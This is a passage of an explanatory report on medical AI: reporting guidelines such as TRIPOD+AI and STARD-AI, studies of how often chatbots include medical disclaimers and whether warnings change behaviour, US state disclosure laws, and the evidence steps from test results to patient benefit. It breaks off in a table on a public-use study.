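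Individual journals decide how far to follow the committee. JMIR, which publishes digital-health journals, strongly recommends registration for some early-stage trials but doesn't require it. It requires randomised pilot trials to follow CONSORT, the general reporting guideline for randomised trials. The Lancet's *Author Guidelines* (2024) require the protocol and CONSORT details with manuscripts that report randomised trials. All primary research articles also need a "Research in context" panel covering the earlier evidence and the implications of the new findings. That panel is a natural place to say how far a system is from use on patients.

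JAMA's editors issued a call for AI papers in September 2025, which Discoveries in Health Policy reproduces in *JAMA's Call for Better Artificial Intelligence Papers* (2025). They expect authors to follow the appropriate guidelines, such as TRIPOD+AI, DECIDE-AI and CLEAR (an imaging checklist). They welcome proof-of-concept studies validated on independent, external data, and call such validation "particularly crucial" for models that sort patients by risk or recommend treatment. They would also like to see fewer new tools and more tests of existing ones in diverse populations. They are interested in how doctors use FDA-cleared products, including off-label, but do not ask authors to state whether their own system has clearance.

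Another specialist journal, NEJM AI, started in December 2023. According to NEJM Group's *NEJM AI to Educate Clinicians About Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medicine* (2023), it would apply the same standards as the New England Journal of Medicine in judging which tools are ready for use. This is an editorial aim that leaves editors and reviewers to judge readiness paper by paper.

Including a sentence on regulatory status is therefore mostly customary. Careful authors do it, and an editor may insist on it. Journals were quicker to regulate the use of AI for writing. AMA Style Insider's *Can JAMA Network Authors Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Content?* reports that by October 2023, 87 of the 100 highest-ranked scientific journals had published guidance on using generative AI to create content.

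### Reporting guidelines by stage of study

A systematic review of 26 reporting guidelines for medical AI, 12 of them for particular medical fields, found no universal, high-quality standard, according to its authors' summary in Springer Nature Communities' *AI in Healthcare*. The eight guidelines in the table below cover most of the stages from a first model to a randomised trial.

| Guideline | Type of study | Items closest to a disclaimer |
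|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Developing or testing a model that predicts a diagnosis or an outcome | Intended purpose and users; limitations; next steps; restrictions on access |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Developing or testing a language model for health care | Intended use; human oversight; performance on the specific task |
| STARD-AI | Measuring diagnostic accuracy | Intended use and clinical role; users' expertise; match between test data and intended patients; limitations |
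| CLAIM | AI research on medical images | Intended use and clinical role; limitations; implications for practice |
| CHART | Testing chatbots that give health advice | Exact model and version; limitations; implications for practice |
| DECIDE-AI | First small-scale use in live care | Stage of evaluation, in the title; errors and harm; whether the results support the intended use |
| SPIRIT-AI | Protocol for a trial | Intended use and users; handling of inputs and outputs; plans for analysing errors |
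| CONSORT-AI | Report of a completed trial | Intended use; interaction between people and the AI; skills users need; analysis of errors |

The X-ray laboratory could reasonably use three of these reporting guidelines for its first paper. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out 27 main items for prediction models, including models that estimate the probability that a patient has a condition now. Under item 3b, authors describe the target population, the model's intended purpose in the care pathway and the intended users. Item 26 covers limitations such as an unrepresentative sample. Three further items on use in practice cover how to handle poor or missing input data, what expertise users need, and what research should come next.

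STARD-AI more closely fits studies that measure accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a 2026 guide for dental imaging, recommends STARD-AI for studies that detect a root fracture or a cyst on an image, and TRIPOD+AI for studies that predict how a lesion will behave. By that reasoning, a study on detecting a collapsed lung falls under STARD-AI, but a paper that also describes how the team trained the model needs TRIPOD+AI too. CLAIM applies because the inputs are medical images.

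*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added or changed 18 items in an older checklist for diagnostic tests, after consultation with more than 240 people. Under item 28, one of the 18, authors report whether a condition is as common in their data as in the patients the system is for, which is especially useful for judging readiness.

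The share of a classifier's alarms that are correct depends on how common the condition is in the images it reads. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 5% of the other X-rays. If half the test images show a collapsed lung, about 94% of its alarms are correct. In a department where one X-ray in 100 shows one, only about 14% are correct.

DECIDE-AI applies once the output can affect a patient's care, so a silent trial still falls under STARD-AI. It requires the title to identify the study as an early clinical evaluation, which makes it the most explicit of the eight guidelines about stage of development. Item 15 comes closest to a statement on readiness. It requires authors to discuss whether their results support the intended use of the system in clinical settings, and they may conclude that the results do not.

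For a full trial, investigators use SPIRIT-AI to write the protocol and CONSORT-AI to report the results. Schneider (2020), in *CONSORT-AI sets standards for reporting on artificial intelligence in trials*, counts 14 new items in CONSORT-AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a 2026 review, recommends that teams document how clinicians review, override or act on a model's advice before its accuracy is settled.

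Language models need their own reporting guidelines because their answers can change with the wording of a prompt, the model version, or from one run to the next. TRIPOD+AI mainly covers models that do not generate text. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* covers those that do, and its authors call it a "living guideline", which they can revise as the models change. CHART is narrower and covers studies that put health questions to a chatbot and grade the answers. Those results mean little unless readers know which version answered and when.

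All eight leave the wording to the authors. DECIDE-AI also deliberately avoids referring to any specific regulatory process, partly because the rules differ between countries. This is sensible for an international checklist, but it means a paper can comply in full without telling readers whether the system is legal to use on patients.

The items on intended use also create a legal difficulty for a prototype. Collins and colleagues suggest that regulators use TRIPOD+AI to align the use reported in papers with the purpose in a device application. A university that has not applied must still state a purpose and name the users, and a device maker would make the same kind of statement, such as "helps emergency doctors find collapsed lungs". In the United States, such a sentence could count as evidence of intended use. The laboratory can reduce this risk by describing the purpose as a question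 under study and stating the system's current status alongside it.

### Rewriting "further validation is needed"

Authors often end a paper on a medical model with the sentence "further validation is needed". Because this is true of almost every model, readers cannot learn from it what the team has already tested, where the model fails, or whether anyone should use it in the meantime.

The table shows how the X-ray laboratory could replace it. The figures are invented.

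| Statement in the paper | Relevant items |
|---|---|
| "We built the classifier to study whether software could help radiologists find 14 conditions on adult chest X-rays in emergency departments." | TRIPOD+AI 3b; STARD-AI 3 and 15d |
| "We tested it only on archived images from the hospital that supplied the training images." | TRIPOD+AI 26; STARD-AI 33 |
| "On images from portable machines, it missed 31 of 88 collapsed lungs (35%; 95% confidence interval 26% to 46%)." | TRIPOD+AI 23a; STARD-AI 31 |
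| "Half of the test images show a collapsed lung, far more than in ordinary emergency care, so a larger share of alarms would be false there." | STARD-AI 28 |
| "The software cannot recognise images that cut off part of a lung. A radiographer removed these before our test." | TRIPOD+AI 27a and 27b |
| "No clinician has used the output in caring for a patient, and no regulator has authorised the system." | None requires this |
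| "These results do not support its use in patient care." | STARD-AI 34; DECIDE-AI 15 if the study were live |
| "We next plan a silent trial on consecutive patients at two other hospitals." | TRIPOD+AI 27c |
| "Researchers can request the weights under a licence that excludes clinical use." | TRIPOD+AI 22; STARD-AI 40a |

This is about 150 words longer than the original, which matters little in a paper. The statements don't have to appear together, and some belong in the methods. But the one about clinicians and regulators should also be in the abstract, although it isn't an abstract item in any checklist.

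The rewritten version is specific but doesn't read like instructions for clinical use. Each statement reports what the team did, found or plans, and none advises doctors on patient care. A radiologist reading it still learns about the weakness on portable machines.

The last row matters for developers who later reuse the model. Items 22 and 40a cover restrictions on access and reuse, so the paper should also state the ban on clinical use, and the statement must match the repository's licence.

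### How often papers follow the guidelines

A recent audit suggests that authors report the ordinary parts of a study well and the parts specific to AI badly. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) examined 19 clinical evaluations of AI for diagnosing glaucoma or tracking its progression, published between January 2020 and May 2023. It scored each against the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline, with one point for every element reported. The papers covered 84.7% of the generic elements, such as objectives and main results, but only 30.3% of those specific to AI, such as errors, user training and whether the results support the intended use. The best paper scored 23 out of 38, the worst scored 11, and none cited DECIDE-AI.

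DECIDE-AI came out only in May 2022, which was too late for many of the reviewed papers to cite. But the later papers did hardly better. Based on the scores and dates listed in the review, the nine papers from before that month averaged 8.2 of the 28 AI-specific points, and the nine from after it averaged 8.4. The highest-scoring paper dates from September 2020.

The audit is probably too harsh on some of these papers. The reviewers classed a study as an early clinical evaluation if patients had given informed consent, but several of the studies seem to have trained and compared classifiers without any doctor acting on the output. Reporting how quickly users learned the system would not have applied to them. Nineteen papers on one disease are also a small sample, and the search ended too early to show what TRIPOD+AI or STARD-AI has changed.

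Older audits found similar gaps. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* (2021) checked models for cancer patients against the original TRIPOD and concluded that reporting needed to improve.

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Clinicians* (Nagendran et al., 2020) is the best-known count of overstated claims, though it is now old. It covers 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with clinicians on medical images. Only nine of the studies were prospective, and six tested the system in a real clinical setting. Yet 61 abstracts reported that the AI performed at least as well as clinicians, and only 31 of the 81 papers included a statement that further prospective studies or trials were necessary.

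Not all of those 61 abstracts were misleading. An abstract can accurately report that a model matched radiologists on a set of archived images without recommending the model for patients. But a busy reader may mistake such a report for a recommendation, and McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, stress how much influence abstracts have by themselves. Collins and colleagues also describe prediction studies as prone to "spin", or interpreting results more favourably than the evidence allows.

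TRIPOD+AI has a separate 13-item checklist for abstracts, which covers the data, the model's performance and an overall interpretation, among other things. It has no item for limitations or intended users. An abstract can therefore meet the whole checklist without giving any reason for caution.

### Whether checklists improve studies

Critics can fairly object that a bad study may comply with every item in a reporting guideline. TRIPOD+AI lets authors state that they prepared no protocol, did not register the study and involved no patients. If the X-ray laboratory tested its classifier on 50 images from its own hospital and said so clearly, the paper could still meet every item. A completed checklist might even make a weak study look respectable.

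Collins and colleagues, who wrote one of the guidelines, say that their checklist is not a tool for appraising quality, but others use such checklists that way. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, a 2025 review that found six eligible studies among 5,987 citations, assessed their quality with DECIDE-AI and looked for patterns in how ready the systems were for clinical use. A high score in such a review shows that researchers described their work fully, but the system may still be unsafe.

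Readers can't judge a study if the paper leaves out how it was done. If some patients' X-rays were in both the training and the test data, for example, the accuracy figure is probably too high, but readers can discover this only if the paper explains how the team divided the images. When the methods are reported, reviewers can use PROBAST+AI to assess the risk of bias in a study's participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 paper on designing a cancer test, recommends using it alongside the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI.

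The effect of a guideline also depends on when a team uses it. A team that consults SPIRIT-AI while writing a protocol has to decide before the first patient arrives how to handle poor images and wrong answers, so the checklist can change the study itself. Teams mostly use TRIPOD+AI when writing up their work, when it can change only the paper. The case for these guidelines therefore seems stronger for protocols than for finished work. McGenity and colleagues cite evidence that guidelines make reporting more complete, particularly when authors know about them, but more complete papers don't necessarily lead to better care.

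Enforcement is the weak point. Collins and colleagues want journals to require a completed checklist showing where each item appears. One team's copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, hosted by the preprint platform Research Square, is an example of what an editor may receive. It gives a location for most items but leaves nine rows blank, including those for sample size, errors and fairness, trial registration, and restrictions on reusing the data and code. Some of that information may be elsewhere in the submission. An editor could return the form and get the missing details within a week, but if the team never worked out how many patients it needed, it can't do so in advance once the study is over.

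## Whether warnings change what people do

Patients are most likely to see the warning that appears on the screen beside the answer. Researchers have tested such warnings mainly on general-purpose chatbots and voice assistants. The results apply to research prototypes only by analogy, but the analogy is close because both kinds of system put a short caution next to an answer that looks finished.

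### How often chatbots include a medical disclaimer

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted how often models include a disclaimer when they answer a medical question or interpret an image. The test set had four parts:

- 500 mammograms, 100 from each of five categories running from normal to highly suspicious;
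- 500 chest X-rays, half of them normal and half showing pneumonia;
- 500 skin images, half benign and half malignant;
- 500 questions based on common internet searches, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results.

Between February and April 2025, the researchers submitted every item three times to models released from 2022 onwards. They paired the images with questions a patient might ask, such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They then used pattern-matching software and manual review to search the answers for phrases like "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Advice to see a doctor did not count, because it does not mention the model's limits.

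For language models answering the written questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. For vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The rates for the 2025 models differ greatly by developer:

| Model | Questions | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
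|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 2.1% | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |

The questions column averages 0.97%, which matches the published figure. But the three image columns average about 10.4%, ten times the published 1.05%, so the published figure may have a misplaced decimal point. If it does, disclaimers on images fell by roughly half after 2023 rather than almost disappearing.

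The other averages also need care because they depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers to questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. Changes within one product are better evidence of a decline. GPT-4o's disclaimer rate on mammograms fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in August and zero by November.

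Disclaimers were most common in answers about symptoms (14.1% across all years) and mental health (12.6%). They were rarest in answers about medication safety and drug interactions (2.5%), where a wrong answer can do harm within hours. When interpreting images, the models included disclaimers more often for high-risk findings. More accurate models included fewer disclaimers, but perhaps only because they tend to be newer.

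Sharma and colleagues queried the models through programming interfaces, not the apps that patients use, so the study could not capture the fixed line at the bottom of the screen in apps such as ChatGPT and Gemini saying that AI can make mistakes. All the models it tested are now old.

Chatbots now rarely state that they are not doctors, but they nearly always tell people with undiagnosed symptoms to see one. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) put 227 real patient queries to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% included advice to consult a medical professional, in some cases only if the symptoms persisted. This result is compatible with the decline in disclaimers, mainly because Reis counted referrals and Sharma and colleagues did not. Reis also classified each answer by its strongest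 element, so an answer with both a disclaimer and a referral counted only as a referral.

Google has said that its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, tell people when to seek expert advice. But Gregory reported in the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that no such disclaimer appears when users first see the medical advice.

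### Trust in inaccurate answers

Missing warnings would matter less if people could recognise a bad answer by reading it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024). They took 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from a telemedicine site and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and 44% of those answers fell into the low-accuracy group. Each of the three experiments had about 100 participants.

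In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, and they were right about half the time, no better than chance. In the second, they rated answers without knowing the source. They judged low-accuracy AI answers valid 87% of the time, compared with 81% for doctors' answers and 95% for accurate AI answers. Their stated willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly among the three types of answer.

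The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because their replies were terse forum posts that participants found harder to understand. "Low accuracy" also included answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate. Still, the participants clearly could not tell which answers were weak.

The third experiment tested source labels, perhaps the simplest kind of disclaimer. The researchers randomly told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. Participants trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had written them. The label made no significant difference to trust in inaccurate answers, where a warning was most needed.

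Evidence on labels from other settings is mixed. Reis cites research in which people were more critical of medical advice labelled as AI-generated, even when the wording was identical. Outside medicine, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that policy messages were almost equally persuasive whether they were attributed to an expert AI, a policy expert or no one.

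Clinicians may react more strongly. Shekar and colleagues had three physicians rate AI answers and doctors' replies with the source shown, and six others rate them with it hidden. The six found no significant difference in quality between the two. The three who knew the source rated the AI answers lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. The evidence is weak because the two groups were different people and nobody was treating a patient. It also does not show that the label improved their judgement, since they may have marked down good answers along with bad ones.

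### The case for mandatory disclaimers

Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to be a "non-optional safety feature" of every medical answer. Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT, one of the researchers behind the source-label experiment, told the Guardian that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust" and prompt people to think more critically. The argument has three premises:

1. People notice the disclaimer.
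2. They understand it as a reason to doubt the answer in front of them.
3. They act on that doubt, for example by checking the answer or calling a doctor.

A disclaimer that fails at any of these steps does not improve safety. Even if all three premises hold, a legal requirement must also do more good than harm.

#### Noticing

A spoken warning is hard to miss. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), 32 people asked four simulated voice assistants questions about medication. Two of the assistants added a disclaimer, and in interviews afterwards the participants could tell which ones had.

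Text on a screen is easier to ignore. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026), a high-school student, surveyed 52 people and found no significant difference in how much they felt influenced by disclaimers in small print, in bold or in a banner. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, slightly below the 3.40 for bold type. The result is weak evidence about placement, but it is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether a warning affected them.

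Habituation is the more serious threat to this premise. Several of Bickmore and colleagues' participants said they would stop taking the warning seriously if they heard it every time. The researchers also cite earlier findings that people pay less attention to warnings on products they know well. But their experiment, like the others on warnings described here, lasted a single session. Someone who has seen "AI can make mistakes" many times probably reacts less than a volunteer seeing a warning for the first time, so these studies may overstate the effect of warnings in daily use.

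#### Understanding

People may draw the wrong conclusion from a disclaimer. One of Bickmore and colleagues' participants liked the warning as a sign of quality, because "real companies always have a disclaimer", while another dismissed it as a legal formality to protect the company. Neither reading gives a reason to doubt the particular answer. One of Todkar's respondents felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. These are only a few remarks, but a disclaimer that falsely reassures people would do more harm than good.

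Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller explanation works better than a generic warning. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only the generic warning at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other four first went through a series of cards that each described a risk, gave an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the reply. The groups' cards differed in whether they covered AI risks in general or health in particular, and in whether they also explained how language models produce such errors. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations.

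People who had read the cards trusted chatbots less for health information than people who had read the generic line (2.73 versus 3.13 on a five-point scale). The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining the mechanism had no clear additional effect.

Participants had learned that chatbots can be wrong, but the cards did not make them more confident about when to rely on one. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, not a significant difference. The cards did raise confidence among people who knew more about AI, but lowered it among people who enjoy analytical thinking less.

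Every group in the study saw a disclaimer, so the results cannot show whether the generic line has any effect. The cards were also closer to a short training course than to a label. A hospital could perhaps require staff to complete something similar before using a new tool, but almost no one with chest pain would take the time to complete it.

#### Acting

Bickmore and colleagues provide the best support for the third premise. In their experiment, the assistant gave only potentially harmful advice, such as a recommendation to take painkillers like aspirin for someone on a blood thinner. After half of the conversations, the assistant added that its information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor". Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 conversations with the disclaimer and in 4 of the 64 without it.

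Participants chose to follow the harmful advice in 54 of the 128 conversations, and the researchers do not report that the disclaimer reduced this number. Hearing the assistant garble their question did reduce it. People who can hear that a machine has misunderstood them have a concrete reason to doubt its advice, which a standard disclaimer does not provide.

These were statements about imaginary situations. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, also relied on stated intentions and found a less consistent pattern. They showed 15 chatbot answers about five health problems to 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. Between 50% and 89% said they would seek a second opinion after answers with a disclaimer, compared with 41% to about 88% after answers without one.

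The advice itself seems to explain more of this variation than the disclaimer does. The 89% came from an answer that told someone with heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous. Most participants recognised this as wrong. Denecke and Gabarron did not vary the disclaimer independently of the advice, and its wording changed from one answer to the next, so they could not isolate the disclaimer's effect.

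Measured behaviour gives less support still. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, recorded what 192 people did while answering eight difficult medical questions with an AI's help. Four of the AI's answers were correct and four were wrong. Participants could click on links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no information about the AI's uncertainty, and the other three saw it in different forms:

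- An overall uncertainty score for each answer did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI, though it made them less sure of their own answers.
- Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%.
- A diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning led people to check less. They clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no uncertainty information, and also searched the web less.

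None of these displays improved accuracy, which stayed between 62% and 66%, and participants in every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers. The diagram may have looked so thorough that people felt no need to look elsewhere. The AI's scores were often overconfident, so better-calibrated scores might have helped more.

Telling people directly to be sceptical does not reliably help. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments in which some participants were told to remain sceptical and check every piece of AI advice. Performance improved in only one of the four.

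These studies show less than is needed to justify mandatory disclaimers. A warning can lower trust, and a warning that refers people to a doctor can make more of them say they will call one. There is little evidence that warnings help people reject wrong answers while keeping right ones. Most of the studies are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and a warning takes almost no effort to add, so developers have no good reason to leave it out. But a regulator should not accept a warning as a substitute for testing the product.

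#### The cost of deterring good use

A warning that lowers trust in all AI advice also lowers trust in the advice that is correct. Zhou and colleagues' cards made people less willing to act on AI advice in general. The example answers came from GPT-5.2 and no professional had validated them, so it is impossible to tell whether the extra distrust was deserved. The cards also made people less inclined to choose a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions and for help with a disability, but people still preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship.

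Referrals have drawbacks too. In Reis's study, two raters judged 77 of the 227 queries suitable for self-care or a later appointment. For most of these, GPT-4o, Claude and Grok still told the patient outright to see a professional. If people followed this advice, clinics would see many patients who did not need to come, and people who learned to ignore it might also ignore it when it mattered. The advice is also not much use to people without regular access to primary care, who are especially likely to ask chatbots for medical advice, according to a survey Reis cites.

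### Fixed warnings and warnings fitted to the question

The obvious remedy is to match the warning to the danger, so that a question about healthy eating gets little or no warning and a question about chest pain gets an urgent instruction. Sharma and colleagues, Denecke and Gabarron, and Reis all favour some version of this. It should slow habituation, because people would see strong warnings less often. Zhou and colleagues found that health-specific cards had more effect than general ones, which also gives the approach some support.

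The wording of a warning also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal phrase about uncertainty worked less well. Subtle hedging is probably not enough. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, one answer told a person with a headache and disturbed vision that it was "probably just eye strain or dehydration". This advice was inaccurate, but 36% of participants thought it was accurate.

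A warning tailored to the query works only if the system recognises the danger. Reis found that all four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent queries, and 156 of the 160 answers to high-urgency queries explicitly told the patient to see a professional. But the models were less good at conveying urgency. GPT-4o told patients to seek help urgently in only 23 of its answers, two of them to low-urgency queries, so at least 19 of its 40 answers to high-urgency queries did not tell the patient to hurry. These counts are approximate, because GPT-4o itself classified the answers and agreed only moderately well with doctors.

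*Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* reports a similar weakness in ten fictional eye emergencies. How often DeepSeek R1's answers to a case included a disclaimer was almost uncorrelated with how often they were potentially harmful. This is the main difficulty with letting a model write its own warnings. A model that mistakes a detached retina for tired eyes will give the wrong advice and, for the same reason, omit the warning.

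Model-generated warnings can also change without notice. In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, researchers who asked four chatbots for homeopathic remedies found that refusals clustered by date and by chatbot. They concluded that medical disclaimers depended more on changes to the software than on the complaint.

A safer design combines a short fixed warning with rules that do not depend on the model's judgement, such as showing an emergency number whenever someone mentions chest pain. Similarly, if the X-ray laboratory's tests show that its classifier misses many collapsed lungs on portable images, its demo page could detect such images from the file's metadata and withhold the result. This avoids the legal problem with detailed warnings and works even if the user reads nothing.

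### State laws on disclaimers and false credentials

California has two laws in this area. The first, AB 3030, took effect on 1 January 2025 and covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages to patients about clinical matters. Each message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the start of a letter or email, throughout an online chat or video, and at the beginning and end of an audio message. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

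The first half of the notice is a source label, and the experiments give little reason to expect it to change what patients do, though patients may still have a right to know who wrote to them. The second half is more promising because it includes a phone number, which tells patients how to respond. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of 127 papers which found that frightening messages work better when they include this kind of instruction.

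AB 3030 requires no notice on a message that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. This is sensible if the review is careful, but a doctor who approves 40 drafts at the end of a shift also meets the condition, and the patient then has no sign that AI was involved.

The second California law, AB 489, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to those who develop or deploy the systems. It prohibits terms in advertising or in the product that imply a licensed human professional is providing the care or advice. The state's licensing boards enforce it, and each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate violation.

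Since May 2025, Utah has required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human before a person first uses them, when the person returns after more than seven days, and whenever the person asks. Spacing out the notice may reduce habituation, but the experiments on medical warnings have not tested this.

A research prototype can fall outside AB 3030 because no clinic uses it to write to patients. AB 489 is more likely to affect a public demo. If a developer reuses the "expert radiologist" prompt from Google's MedGemma sample code, and the model then introduces itself to a Californian visitor as a radiologist, the developer may have broken the law, even with "not for clinical use" at the top of the page.

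## From a good test result to benefit for patients

Warnings do little to help people reject wrong answers, so a patient's safety depends mainly on how well a system works when someone relies on it. The X-ray laboratory's paper reports how often its classifier was right about archived images. For a patient to benefit, the output must also reach a clinician in time and lead to a better decision, and that decision must improve the patient's health.

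### Six steps of evidence

Evidence usually builds up in six steps, each with its own approvals and reporting guidelines.

| Step | What the team does | What it can find out for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Runs the model on held-back cases from the source of its training data | Whether the model learned anything that applies beyond its training cases |
| Test at other sites | Runs it on archived cases from hospitals that supplied no training data | Whether it depends on the first hospital's patients, machines or habits |
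| Silent trial | Runs it on live data while hiding the output from those giving care | Whether it copes with cases as they arrive, including poor images and missing information |
| Early live use | Lets a few clinicians or patients use the output under close supervision | What people do with the output and how it fits into their work |
| Randomised trial | Lets chance decide who receives care with the system | Whether patients do better because of it |
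| Monitoring after release | Tracks results in routine use | Rare harms, and the effects of new software versions or a changing mix of patients |

Later steps cost more, and from early live use onwards a wrong output can hurt someone. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on developing medical AI around patient outcomes, recommends using silent trials to learn how a model behaves in new conditions before paying for a randomised trial.

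Developers sometimes skip steps. Epic, an American maker of hospital record software, supplied many hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model on about 27,700 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Epic later overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own data before using it.

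### The same accuracy at 50% and 1% prevalence

A positive result can be much more or less likely to be correct at a new site, even if the model performs exactly as well there. As in the collapsed-lung example, that likelihood depends on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease.

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those without it (its specificity). The table shows its results for 10,000 people.

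| | 50% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 5,000 | 100 |
| True positives | 4,500 | 90 |
| People without the disease | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| False positives | 500 | 990 |
| All positive results | 5,000 | 1,080 |
| Share of positive results that are true | 90% | 8.3% |

The general formula for the last row is:

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

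At 1% prevalence, this gives 0.009 ÷ 0.108, so about one in twelve positive results is true. For half of the positive results to be true at that prevalence, the specificity would have to rise to about 99.1%. A team can raise specificity by setting a higher threshold for a positive result, but the classifier will then miss more people who have the disease.

Research datasets often resemble the 50% column, because teams collect extra cases of the disease to have enough to study. Screening programmes are closer to the 1% column. Sensitivity may also fall in screening, since disease in people who feel well tends to be earlier and less obvious than in hospital patients.

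### Microsoft's test on 304 difficult cases

Microsoft tested its diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, on cases in which every patient had something wrong. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which uses 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* chose for being difficult and instructive. A doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a final diagnosis. One language model answers from the case file and invents plausible results for tests that the original doctors never ordered. Another grades the diagnosis.

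The orchestrator makes a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests that would add little. The panel helped in the case of a hospital patient who had drunk hand sanitiser. It asked directly about hand sanitiser and reached the diagnosis for $795, while OpenAI's o3 model without the panel ordered a brain scan, spent $3,431 and reached the wrong diagnosis.

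At its most accurate setting, the orchestrator running on o3 diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly at an average cost of $7,184. A cheaper setting reached 79.9% for about $2,400. Twenty-one British and American doctors attempted the 56 newest cases and averaged 19.9% correct at a cost of $2,963. o3 alone diagnosed 78.6% correctly for $7,850, so the orchestrator did more to reduce costs than to improve accuracy.

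The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. They were all generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and the researchers barred them from using search engines or other online sources because the answers had been published online. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that the doctors' 19.9% score does not measure how often they would be right at work.

None of the patients were healthy or had a minor illness, which is a bigger limitation for clinical use. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives and that their results do not establish clinical efficacy. A system that flagged a possible rare disease in every patient could do well on this test, but in an ordinary clinic it would lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies for many people.

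### Medical advice for the public

Members of the public may not know which symptoms to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much this matters with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

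The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and ran a version in which another language model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
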